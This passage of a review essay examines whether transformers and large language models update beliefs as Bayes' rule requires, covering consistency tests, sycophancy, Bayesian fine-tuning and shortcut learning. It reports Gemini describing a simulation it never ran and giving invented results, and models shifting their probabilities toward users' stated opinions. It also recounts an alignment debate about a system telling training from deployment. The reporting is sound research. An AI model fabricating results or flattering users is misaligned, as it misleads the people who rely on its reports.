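The LSTM, an older design that compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size memory, could keep track of which outputs had been used but could not update beliefs about a hidden state that keeps changing. Mamba, a newer design in which the input controls what the memory keeps, did this better than the transformer. But it took longer to learn the recall task, in which the network reads a list of paired symbols and then has to give the partner of one of them. The multilayer perceptron, a plain network without memory or attention, barely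 reduced its uncertainty in the mapping task even though it received the whole sequence at once.

Agarwal and colleagues caution that these results come from one training procedure, and that others might narrow the gaps. Their own figures support this. The transformer in the table had an error of 0.049 bits on the hidden Markov task, while one of about the same size that they had optimised for the task had an error of 0.000075 bits.

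### Inferring what kind of rule applies

In the mapping task, every sequence followed the same kind of rule. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) tested whether a transformer can also infer which kind of rule a sequence follows. In one experiment, half the sequences used an arbitrary mapping of 16 numbers, and half used a rotation, which adds the same amount to every number and wraps around at 16, as a clock does at 12.

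Suppose the first two pairs are 2→5 and 7→10. The first pair is equally likely under either kind of rule, but if the rule is a rotation, it has to be "add 3". The second pair is then certain under a rotation but has a probability of only 1/15 under an arbitrary mapping, so the odds are now 15:1 in favour of a rotation, a probability of 0.94. A third matching pair raises the odds to 210:1, a probability of 0.995. Bayes' rule favours the simpler explanation here without any extra preference for simplicity, because a narrow class of rules assigns higher probabilities to the outcomes it predicts, and so becomes more probable when they occur.

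A small transformer learned to do this with an average error of 0.12 bits, and a larger one got down to 0.005. But both used numbers whose meanings stayed fixed throughout training. When the researchers reshuffled the symbols for every sequence and supplied a key at the start, the error rose to 1.28 bits, and a network 112 times as large still had an error of 1.17. Bayes' rule gives equivalent answers whatever the symbols are called, so the higher error was a failure of the networks. They could learn the parts separately, and one trained only to decode the key was 100% accurate, but one that had to decode the key and then add was right 18.6% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

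Reshuffling did no harm when the rule was a set of swaps (if 2 goes to 5, 5 goes to 2), with an error of 0.009 bits. Dalal and colleagues suggest that this was easier because the network only has to find an earlier match, which attention does well. Networks failed completely on rules that multiply and then add, even with fixed numbers, and a network nine times as large did no better. The researchers did not try the training schedule that had helped with rotations, so such rules may still be learnable.

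In all these cases, the posterior predictive had the lowest possible loss, but training did not always find it. The networks that failed on reshuffled rotations had correctly learned that outputs never repeat, but otherwise treated every mapping as arbitrary. This gave them a good rule for half of their training data and no hypothesis for the rest. Even the network that eventually succeeded on rotations stayed in this state for about 80,000 training steps when it trained without the special schedule. So the theorem alone does not justify treating a particular network's probabilities as posteriors without testing the network on the kind of problem in question.

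### What a match with the posterior leaves open

These experiments concern posteriors over the hidden variables of a task, such as the mapping behind a sequence. Agarwal and colleagues state that the experiments do not show that the network has a posterior over its own weights. The weights are fixed, and the network's probabilities do not account for uncertainty about whether those weights are right.

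A network can be built to represent uncertainty about its weights. In *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, Rochussen and Fortuin (2026) use auxiliary networks to read a data set and infer a posterior over the weights of a Bayesian neural network, while learning the prior over those weights from many related data sets. They explain that networks that learn to map data directly to predictions do poorly after training on only a few tasks because the same weights store the prior and carry out the inference, so engineers cannot restrain an overfitted prior without also weakening the inference. Their design separates the two, so they can hold part of the prior fixed when tasks are scarce.

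Averages can also hide rare failures. An average divergence of 8.2 × 10⁻⁴ nats could come from small errors on every sequence, or from an error of 0.82 nats on one sequence in a thousand and none on the others. Training does little to correct such a rare error, because correcting it hardly changes the average loss.

Natural language is far more complicated than a mapping of 20 symbols. Moreover, a network that predicts text perfectly has learned how often people write things, which may differ from how often those things happen. Wu cites a 2021 study by Paik and colleagues, in which text-only language models' estimates of the colours of objects followed the frequencies in text more closely than they followed people's judgements. A model could therefore be an ideal Bayesian about text and still be wrong about the world. Researchers have to test directly whether large language models update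 their beliefs correctly.

Wu's main objection is philosophical. Bayes' rule describes how probabilities shift among hypotheses, but it does not explain how a learner came to understand those hypotheses. Hume thought that people get the idea that one event necessitates another from a feeling of expectation, which develops after they repeatedly see the two together. Rival theories explain the idea differently but can make the same predictions, so correct predictions cannot show which theory is right. Wu accepts that some Bayesian models learn new causal concepts, but argues that they do so using mechanisms beyond Bayes' rule.

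Wu also asks what a correct posterior shows about the rest of a system's behaviour, and imagines two machines that must respond to a 0 or a 1. A hidden switch determines whether the right response is to copy the digit or flip it. Both machines start with a probability of one half for "flip", update it correctly after an example, and report it accurately when asked. One uses this probability to choose its responses, while the other always copies. Their reports match at every step, but the second machine gets every response wrong when the switch is set to "flip".

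This means that a system could report excellent probabilities and act on something else. To rule that out, someone would have to show that the reported probability drives the action, for example by changing it inside the system and observing what the system does. The experiments with transformers are still just as strong as evidence about prediction, since the researchers measured the predictions themselves.

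### Is there a sharp choice between the two?

If training for prediction pushes networks towards Bayes' rule, explicit inference and learned prediction may not be competing approaches. AI safety researchers debated this in 2021, after *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021) presented a learner that tracks the posterior of many hypotheses and gets help from a person when the leading ones disagree. Evan Hubinger objected that nobody would train a powerful system this way. He argued that Bayesian inference takes so much computation that, for almost any amount of computing power, a more efficient method such as gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, would do better.

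Vanessa Kosoy replied that there is "no sharp dichotomy" between the two. She expects any algorithm that learns from a reasonably small number of examples to approximate Bayesian inference with some sufficiently rich prior. Hubinger agreed that gradient descent must be doing something roughly Bayesian, but did not think this gave it the useful guarantees of Bayesian methods. He thought it was more like finding the single most probable hypothesis than keeping a whole posterior. Paul Christiano made the same comparison.

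The difference can be large. Suppose there are 1,024 equally probable hypotheses that make definite yes-or-no predictions, and one is always right. A learner that follows a single surviving hypothesis could make 1,023 mistakes, if each wrong hypothesis fails at a different time. Following the majority of surviving hypotheses leads to at most 10 mistakes, because each one eliminates at least half of the remaining hypotheses. In the discussion, michaelcohen called the bad case far-fetched, since a typical early observation would refute a large share of the wrong hypotheses at once. Christiano was less reassured, because the dangerous hypotheses are those that almost never make mistakes until a mistake matters.

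The later experiments with transformers partly support Kosoy. After five pairs, the trained transformer spread its probability almost evenly over 15 outputs, as a full posterior would, whereas a network that had settled on one mapping would have put all its probability on one output. However, Hubinger and Christiano were comparing the whole network to a single hypothesis, and these experiments do not address that comparison. A network can average almost perfectly over the mappings it met in training and still be a single hypothesis about what kinds of mapping exist.

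Kosoy suggested training a predictor on artificial environments drawn from a broad prior, and rewarding it for asking a person when it is unsure. Apart from the reward for asking, this is much like a prior-data fitted network. Hubinger doubted that such training could produce a system able to accomplish things in the world. It has since produced TabPFN, a leading method for tables, but that is a much narrower achievement. Kosoy's argument for safety also assumed that the real world would look like another draw from the training prior, so that the system could not tell whether it was being trained or used. Hubinger thought this unrealistic for any competitive system, because even the date in a piece of text could reveal the difference. They agreed that this assumption was the difficulty, and the proof about cross-entropy depends on it too.

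## Do language models revise their beliefs as Bayes' rule requires?

The small transformers that came very close to exact posteriors were trained only on the task in question, whereas large language models are trained on many kinds of text. To test how a large language model revises its beliefs, researchers must first decide what counts as a belief. They either ask the model for a probability and use the number it writes, or measure the probability it assigns to particular next words, such as "Yes" and "No". *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) treats stated probabilities as commitments that users rely on, regardless of how the model produced them. This is enough to test whether the probabilities are consistent with each other and whether they change correctly in response to evidence.

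### Three tests

The traditional way to show that someone's probabilities are incoherent is a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) looked for such bets in the answers of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one conversation the model gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026, and in another it gave an 88% chance that China would not. Someone with those beliefs should be willing to pay 35p for a ticket that pays £1 if China does, and 88p for one that pays £1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so they would spend £1.23, get £1 back and lose 23p for certain. But *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that incoherent beliefs can still be sincere, because a decision-maker can act on probabilities that contradict each other.

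The martingale test checks how forecasts change over time. A *martingale* is a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value, and a rational forecast should be one. Rational forecasters can expect to change their minds, but not in a particular direction on average, because their forecasts should already include anything they expect to learn. On the production line, a flagged part had a 0.154 probability of being defective. A second flag, which has a probability of 0.181, would raise this to 0.766, and a pass would lower it to 0.019. The expected value after the second test is therefore 0.181 × 0.766 + 0.819 × 0.019 = 0.154, the same as before it. If an inspector's estimates tended to rise with each test, including tests on good parts, the inspector would be overreacting to flags or ignoring passes.

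Researchers can also measure the distance between a model's probabilities and the exact posterior, usually as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. Computing the posterior requires a known prior and likelihood, so they either invent a problem with both fixed or ask the model for its own prior and likelihood. This is the most demanding of the three tests. For example, a model that gave every coin a 50% chance of heads, even after a hundred heads in a row, would be coherent and its forecasts would never drift, but its probabilities would be far from the posterior of anyone who thought the coin might be biased.

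### Drift and order

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied the martingale test to the models of the time, from Llama 2 to GPT-4. They imagine a company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a drug trial and asks a language model to fill in the rest. The model can predict the next patient's result directly, or it can generate results for other patients first. Generated results contain no new information, so the two predictions should agree when averaged over many repetitions.

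Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. In one experiment, they showed models 50 flips of a biased coin and had them generate more. Over the next 25 flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 flips, more models fell outside that range. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, all but one of the models failed even on short sequences. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also both failed on simple written records of symptoms and diseases.

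The failures on long sequences are the weaker part of this evidence because, as Falck and colleagues note, a small chance of error at each step adds up. If that chance were 1%, 22% of 25-step sequences and 63% of 100-step sequences would contain an error. Accumulated error explains the failures on short sequences less well, but those failures don't show how much worse the models' predictions were as a result.

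Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, tried to quantify a related failure. Bayes' rule gives the same answer whatever order independent examples come in, but reordering the examples in a prompt often changes a language model's answer. Suppose the right probability of heads is 0.70, and a model outputs 0.75 with the examples in one order and 0.65 in another. The average of the two outputs is exactly right, but a user sees the output for only one order, which adds about 0.009 bits of prediction loss on average. Chlon and colleagues proved that the expected loss is always the sum of the loss from the error in the average prediction and the extra loss from relying on a single order.

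They then measured the total on two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion *parameters* (the adjustable weights of the network). After 256 examples, the models' predictions were 0.020 and 0.011 bits worse than the exact posterior predictive when there were two possible outcomes, and 0.039 and 0.022 bits worse when there were four. These errors are small, but simply counting frequencies would also come close to the Bayesian answer after 256 examples. The comparison is more informative with few examples, because frequency counting gives zero probability to any outcome that hasn't yet occurred, while the models, like a Bayesian, gave it some probability. The models did less well at predicting numbers that followed a noisy straight line, where the smaller model was still 0.131 bits from the posterior predictive after 100 examples.

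*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) also found that models broadly updated correctly on coin flips, and that most of their errors came from poor priors. The order of the questions can matter as well as the order of the evidence. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), two models shifted their estimates in the direction Bayes' rule requires when judging whether a man or a woman was a doctor or a nurse, but their stated posteriors depended on which question came first.

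Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the martingale test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answer the same question many times in a row with its earlier answers in view. Its probabilities for the options drifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. Starting the list with a few answers from separate runs greatly reduced the drift. So did *fine-tuning* (further training for a particular purpose) with a penalty for drifting. They acknowledge that a level average is necessary for a martingale but not sufficient. It also doesn't mean that the model has settled on good probabilities. Kim and colleagues suggest that the list of past answers summarizes the model's uncertainty, which then steadies its next answer. If so, the same feedback could also steady a mistaken belief.

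### Too little and too much

In the odds form of Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of their likelihoods. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) used this in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* to compare the updates that models make with the updates that their own likelihoods imply. In one case, the text says "I prefer reading social observers" and then "My favourite author is", and the hypotheses are Jane Austen and William Shakespeare. If a model gives the first sentence four times the probability coming from a fan of Austen as from a fan of Shakespeare, reading it should multiply its odds of Austen over Shakespeare by four.

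The *Bayesian coherence coefficient* is the correlation between the logarithms of this expected factor and of the factor by which the odds actually change, calculated here over 6,460 comparisons. A second measure, the slope, gives the size of the actual updates relative to the expected ones. Both would be 1 for a perfect Bayesian.

| Model family | Parameters, in billions | Coherence coefficient | Slope |
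|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 → 1.61 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.35 → 0.33 |
| Pythia | 0.21 → 12.00 | 0.51 → 0.68 | 0.34 → 0.40 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 → 10.31 | 0.59 → 0.69 | 0.30 → 0.35 |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 → 8.03 | 0.66 → 0.74 | 0.38 → 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 → 14.77 | 0.67 → 0.74 | 0.39 → 0.48 |

The coefficient rose steadily with size. Across all the models, its correlation with the logarithm of the number of parameters was 0.906. But a correlation doesn't measure how large the updates are, and every model updated too little. Even with the best slope, 0.48, evidence that should multiply the odds by four only about doubles them. Imran and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect it has to do with the evidence sentences being much less probable, as strings of words, than the names they bear on. They also warn that a string's probability may be a poor measure of belief. Atwell and colleagues used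 stated probabilities instead and found no clear benefit from size. Mistral, with 7 billion parameters, was less consistent than a Llama model with 1 billion.

Other experiments found errors in the opposite direction. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, on biochemical optimisation problems. The models overreacted to new data, and the first update seemed to overwrite most of their initial beliefs. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, found both kinds of error in a single model. When Llama 3.1 70B estimated poker hands, it neglected how common each type of hand was. Its answers were also closer to a calculation from the cards alone than to one that took the opponent's actions into account. No general correction,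 such as doubling every update, would therefore make language models Bayesian.

Enforcing Bayes' rule might not improve language models' answers. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measured how far several ways for a model to take in evidence departed from an exact update. Some came close, while others looked like a learned heuristic. The heuristic updates often did better on the task than the exact calculation. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' probabilistic assumptions are misspecified. The explicit model of the production line had the same problem after the sensor drifted, when it calculated correctly from a false likelihood. A language model's quick answer may draw on information from its training text that its stated prior and likelihoods leave out.

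### What written steps and code change

Filbry and colleagues carried out the broadest test so far, in October 2026. They first tested coherence, since numbers that break the rules of probability are not a posterior. They wrote 30 scenarios based on forecasting questions, ten for each of three rules. The first rule is that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1. The second is that a narrow event cannot be more probable than a broader one that includes it. Gemini broke this rule when it gave Russia a 60% chance of holding at least 70% of Donbas on a certain date and an 80% chance of holding at least 75%. The third is that two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability, but Gemini gave 3% to "at least 1,000 deaths" in a conflict between India and Pakistan and 10% to a death toll in "four figures".

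The violation rate was above half for almost every combination of model and rule when each question was asked in a separate conversation. It fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4, a smaller Google model, when the questions were asked one after another in the same conversation. The test counts a mismatch of any size as a violation, and the models' answers vary somewhat from run to run, so noise may account for some of the violations. But many of the mismatches were large, and the improvement within a conversation suggests that the models can apply the rules when the conversation includes their earlier answers.

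Filbry and colleagues suggest that separate conversations do not share a lasting set of beliefs. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, found a similar instability within single conversations. They told models to secretly choose one of ten numbers and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After each turn, they asked for the number in a separate copy of the conversation. GPT-4o's answer changed after 43% of turns on average. This drift was a problem only while the choice was not written down.

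Filbry and colleagues tested updating with two games. In one, 20 Questions, a model has to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. It keeps a list of candidate animals and rates how well each fits all the answers so far. There is no external standard for these ratings, so the researchers also asked the model how probable each answer was for each animal, and combined these probabilities by multiplying them, following Bayes' rule. If the model gives one answer a probability of 0.9 for an otter and another answer 0.5, the otter's weight under Bayes' rule should be 0.45. The game therefore tests whether the model's overall rating of each animal agrees with the probabilities it gives for individual answers.

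ProteinWorld provides an external standard for judging a model's beliefs. Each game takes place in a newly generated world with eight invented types of protein and six possible experiments, and the model has to work out which type a protein is. The prompt gives the prior and every distribution needed to calculate the posterior, and since the names and numbers are new, the model can't have memorised the answer. In the simple version, an experiment reveals one attribute of the protein exactly, and a short formula gives the posterior.

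In one small example, four proteins were equally probable at the start, and an experiment measured an attribute at −1.466. For a protein called Xylocorein, the attribute has a normal distribution with mean −0.784 and variance 0.430, so the likelihood of the observation is 0.354. For Nebulase, with mean 0.943 and variance 0.808, it is 0.012. The other two proteins are practically ruled out, so the posterior probability of Xylocorein is 0.354/(0.354 + 0.012), or 0.967. Gemma 4 gave it 0.643 when it had to answer at once. With its reasoning mode on, the model wrote out each likelihood, applied Bayes' rule and arrived at 0.967.

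This example is typical of the wider results. Without reasoning, all five models soon diverged from the exact posterior in both games. The stronger ones often picked the right protein in ProteinWorld but gave it the wrong probability, and the weaker ones did no better than guessing. The errors also affected which experiments the models ran, because the models chose each one based on their current beliefs. By the end, the probability they gave to the true answer was on average at least 30 percentage points lower than that given by an ideal Bayesian that chose its own experiments.

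Three of the five models had a reasoning mode. With it on, they came very close to the exact posterior in the simple version of ProteinWorld, however many experiments they had seen, and Gemma 4 matched the ideal Bayesian throughout. The remaining errors came from arithmetic mistakes or from reaching the length limit before the last step. In 20 Questions, where there is no formula to follow, reasoning helped all three models, but they still fell short of the ideal Bayesian. The best of them stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

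Reasoning alone was not enough for the hard version, in which the attributes depend on one another and the measurements are noisy. No formula gives the likelihood in this version, so the practical method is to simulate many proteins of each type and count how often they produce the observed results. Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem correctly, noted that it had no exact solution and named the right method. It then described running a simulation, which it could not do, and reported the supposed results. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it made rough approximations. Once it could run code, it wrote a correct program that drew a million samples for each protein.

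| Protein | Reference posterior | Reasoning only | Told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

The invented simulation gave 85% to a protein whose correct probability was 26%. The rough approximation was worse in one way, because it gave zero to two proteins whose correct combined probability was 42%, and under Bayes' rule no later evidence can raise a probability of zero. With code, Gemini matched the ideal Bayesian over the full set of games. Not every model invents results, since Gemma 4, in the same situation, noted that it couldn't run code and went straight to approximation.

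### When the user has an opinion

Language models tend to agree too readily with their users, which researchers call *sycophancy*. This is easy to confuse with good reasoning, because a user's opinion can be evidence. If a user who has read a contract says it is probably valid, a model that knows less should become more confident that the contract is valid. Atwell and colleagues treat sycophancy as an error in updating beliefs, and try to separate it from the change in belief that the user's opinion justifies.

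In this study, models estimated probabilities for three kinds of question: how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether people in a given country would find some behaviour acceptable. Each model saw the same evidence under three conditions. The first included no opinion, the second included a named third person's belief that the outcome would occur, and the third presented that belief as the user's own ("I believe"). The measure of sycophancy is the shift in probability between the second and third conditions, which differ only in who holds the opinion.

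For Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, the third person's opinion made almost no difference, but the user's shifted the log odds by 1.16. That multiplies the odds by about 3.2, enough to take a probability from 50% to 76%. For GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the shifts due to the user were only about 0.07, which would take 50% to less than 52%. A small extra shift could be reasonable, because a user may know more about their own case than a stranger does, but that doesn't seem to justify trebling the odds while giving the stranger's opinion almost no weight.

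Atwell and colleagues also compared each stated posterior with the one that Bayes' rule gives from the model's own prior and likelihoods. Suppose a model gives an outcome a prior of 0.5, and gives the evidence a probability of 0.6 if the outcome occurs and 0.3 if it doesn't. The posterior should be 0.67. If what the user says then moves the model's stated posterior from 0.75 to 0.80, the error grows, but if it moves it from 0.55 to 0.65, the error shrinks. In the experiments, sycophancy mostly increased the error when a model had already updated too far and reduced it when the model had updated too little. Sycophancy could therefore look like an improvement on a test that measures only accuracy, even though the model's probability moved for a bad reason.

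### Training the skill in

Writing out steps or code takes time, so it would be useful if a model's quick answers were already close to Bayesian. In a 2026 *Nature Communications* paper, Qiu and colleagues tried to achieve this by training language models to imitate an ideal Bayesian. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes the method as supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's weights so that its answers match examples.

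The training task was to recommend flights. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It is then told which one the user preferred. The user's priorities stay the same throughout, so the model can infer them from earlier choices. Qiu and colleagues trained one copy of a model on the flights that users preferred, and another on the recommendations of a Bayesian program that had only the information given to the model, and was therefore sometimes wrong.

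Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, examined these models, mainly versions of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. On new cases, the copy trained on the Bayesian program's recommendations agreed with the program 84% of the time, and the copy trained on the right answers agreed 69% of the time. The original model agreed about a third of the time, which is close to chance. The first copy should have some advantage, because only it was trained to match the program. But it also behaved more like a Bayesian when it was wrong. It tended to favour the program's second choice, and its uncertainty followed the program's more closely than the second copy's did.

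A likely reason is that the right answer often depends on things the evidence hasn't yet settled. Suppose a user's first choice was both the cheapest flight and the only direct one. In the next round, the cheapest flight has a stop. The user's actual choice shows whether they care more about price or a direct flight, but nobody could have inferred this from the first round, so a model trained on that choice is partly learning from an answer it could only have guessed. The Bayesian program's answer depends only on what the evidence supports.

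Tsvilodub and colleagues then looked inside the models with *probes*, simple functions fitted to recover a quantity from a network's internal activity. They could recover approximate beliefs about the user's priorities from the middle layers of both trained copies, more accurately in the copy trained on the Bayesian program. When they transferred that copy's internal beliefs into the other copy, the other copy's recommendations became more Bayesian, but still less so than those of the first. The other copy therefore had worse beliefs and also used them less well. The transfer also shows that the internal beliefs affect the recommendations, although no single layer or position in the text accounted for this partial effect.

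Atwell and colleagues report that the benefits of Qiu and colleagues' training appear to extend beyond the task the models trained on. The tests by Tsvilodub and colleagues provide less evidence of this because they used only the flight task. Both copies handled a new order of evidence and one random choice by the user, and both did worse with three random choices, as they should. The training produced a form of amortised inference. The model gives better quick answers, but nobody can read its prior or change it by editing a number.

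Training for consistency can also reduce one error while increasing another. Atwell and colleagues fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter Llama on the 600 of its own answers that best agreed with Bayes' rule. The extra shift when an opinion came from the user rather than a third person fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the shift due to a third person's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66. A second method, which rewarded the more consistent of two candidate answers, left these shifts at 0.41 and 0.29. With both methods, the total effect of the user's opinion fell by less than half.

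### Quick answers and worked answers

The experiments suggest that a language model's quick answer is a learned heuristic, even when the question is about probabilities. The answer usually moves in the right direction, but by an amount that depends on the order of the examples, the wording of the question and whose opinion the prompt mentions. The same model can carry out explicit inference if it has room to write down the prior and the likelihoods, and a computer to do the sums too long to write out. Gemma 4's 0.643 and 0.967 came from the same weights, so whether a language model "is Bayesian" depends partly on how people run it.

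ProteinWorld is a favourable case for explicit inference because the prompt contained the right hypotheses and all the probabilities. For most questions, a model would have to supply these itself, and the results of Chen and colleagues suggest that it would often supply poor ones. A model can also describe a calculation it never ran, as Gemini did with its invented simulation. Anyone can check a program by rerunning it, but a user who saw only Gemini's description of its method would have had no reason to doubt the numbers.

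Most of these experiments used models much weaker than the best of late 2026. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, the newest models that Filbry and colleagues tested, have only 26 to 35 billion parameters, and Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025. Much of the other work used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, or GPT-4 and its predecessors. Today's best models can probably do at least as well as these older ones when they can use reasoning and code. I am less certain that their quick answers have also become accurate, because larger models were more consistent in Imran and colleagues' tests but not clearly so in Atwell and colleagues' tests.

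## How do learned heuristics fail?

A learned heuristic fails when the features it relies on are no longer correlated with the right answer. In the Waterbirds data set, a standard test of this, a network has to tell waterbirds from land birds in images made by pasting birds onto photographs of land or water. Waterbirds in the training images usually have water behind them, so a network can score well by using the background. It then mistakes a duck in a forest for a land bird. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) described failures of this kind, and researchers still call such rules shortcuts.

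### Why training selects shortcuts

Suppose every waterbird in the training pictures is on water and every land bird is on land. A network that recognises birds and a network that recognises water can then give the same answer for every training picture. Both have the same training loss, so the loss gives no reason to prefer the one people want. D'Amour and colleagues called this *underspecification* in 2022. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) concludes that standard tests cannot provide assurance that a widely used, generally intelligent system is safe, because two networks can do equally well on the training data and behave differently elsewhere.

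When the loss doesn't decide between two solutions, simplicity often does. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues explain this using singular learning theory, Watanabe's mathematical account of how neural networks and similar models generalise. It describes a Bayesian posterior over a network's weights. After n training examples, the log odds of a simple solution u against a complex solution v are roughly

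n × [L(v) − L(u)] + [λ(v) − λ(u)] × log n

where L is a solution's average loss and λ measures its complexity. The first term favours the solution that fits the data better, and the second favours the simpler one.

Suppose recognising birds has a complexity 5 higher than recognising backgrounds, and a few training pictures have the wrong background, raising the background rule's average loss by 0.01. After 1,000 pictures, the log odds are −10 + 34.5 = 24.5, strongly favouring the background. After 10,000, they are −100 + 46.1 = −53.9, strongly favouring the bird. But if the background always matches, the first term is zero and the odds in favour of the background grow as n⁵, where n is the number of pictures, so more data of the same kind makes the problem worse.

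Ordinary training does not sample from this posterior, so the formula is only a rough guide to what real networks learn. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives a similar explanation for ordinary training: shortcuts typically use simple circuits, which dominate the signal that adjusts the weights. The formula also implies that a Bayesian neural network could learn the same shortcut, because the preference for simplicity that helped small transformers recognise rotations would here favour reliance on the background.

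### Arithmetic by many small rules

A language model's answer can depend on hundreds of small rules at once. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama 3 8B completes problems such as "226 − 68 =" without writing out any steps. They located the responsible parts of the network by *activation patching*, which meant running the model on one problem, replacing a single component's output with its output from another problem, and measuring how the probabilities of the two answers changed. They found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt. Individual neurons in the second half of the network then raise the scores of possible answers. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to get the right answer.

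Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is very active when a subtraction's result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to remainders, to patterns of digits, or to two equal numbers. No single neuron has to identify 158 as the answer. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of answers from 150 to 180, another those from 130 to 160, and a third those ending in 8. Only 158 gets a higher score from all three. If the second neuron fails to respond, 158 ties with 168 and 178.

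To test whether the model uses these rules, the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and it fell less on other problems. The model still solved many of the problems because other neurons supported the same answers. In a second test, the researchers chose which neurons to switch off for each problem based on the patterns it fitted. In Pythia, a model with copies available from different stages of training, switching off 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage they examined. Pythia therefore seems to have relied on heuristics since early in training.

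On average, more neurons matched the problems the model got wrong than the ones it got right, so a shortage of rules does not explain its mistakes. But the neurons that matched the problems it got wrong gave the correct answer slightly less support in total.

Later studies found more structure in how models add. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that three models represent numbers partly as positions on circles, like the hands of clocks, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. When a model adds 26 and 68, the hand with period 100 turns by 26 hundredths of a circle and then 68 hundredths, ending at 94. The hand with period 10 turns by six tenths and then eight tenths, ending at 4, the last digit. This method is closer to a general algorithm than to a list of special cases. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the exact step that combines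 the two numbers, and they accept that the method may be one of several. GPT-J, the model they studied most closely, got 80.5% of sums right.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) identified 28 neurons in one layer of a Llama model that are central to addition. Switching them off reduced accuracy from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in that layer reduced it only to 86%. These neurons fall into groups with different periods. A neuron with period 10 responds to a particular last digit. This could also count as one of the small rules Nikankin and colleagues described, so the two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) found that a combination of heuristics best explained how models compare quantities, but its methods could not rule out that the models also compute exact answers.

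A model can also have a mechanism that works when a problem is written one way, yet fail when the same problem is written differently. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested Llama 3 8B on the same multiplications in three formats. It solved 96.9% of them as Python code, 75.4% as plain symbols and 65.3% as word problems, even though many of the same neurons were important in each format. For problems that the model had solved in one format and failed in another, the researchers copied these neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, and 80% to 85% of the failed multiplications. But the copied activity may have already contained the answer, so while the experiment is good evidence that the formats share the last stage of the calculation, it doesn't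 explain why the model went wrong.

### Orbits without gravity

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* describes networks that failed on a new task with familiar data. One was a transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions in solar systems it had not seen.

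The researchers then trained the network further to output the force of gravity on a planet, and used a program to search for the formula that best described the network's outputs. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the program found F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. Four other samples each gave a different formula, none close to Newton's. When the researchers applied the same search to a simple model given the true masses, positions and velocities, the search recovered Newton's law every time.

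The specific formulas are not very informative, because if the network's outputs follow no simple law, the search will return whatever happens to fit each sample. But the results show that the network was not consistently applying Newton's law, even though that law generated all of its training data.

The paper's main test, the *inductive bias probe*, doesn't require a formula. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to fill gaps in its data in some ways rather than others. The researchers create many small data sets in which the output depends only on the true state of the world. They train a separate copy of the network on each one and compare how the copies extrapolate. If the network has learned the right world model, each copy should give the same output for inputs that represent the same state, and often different outputs for inputs that represent different states.

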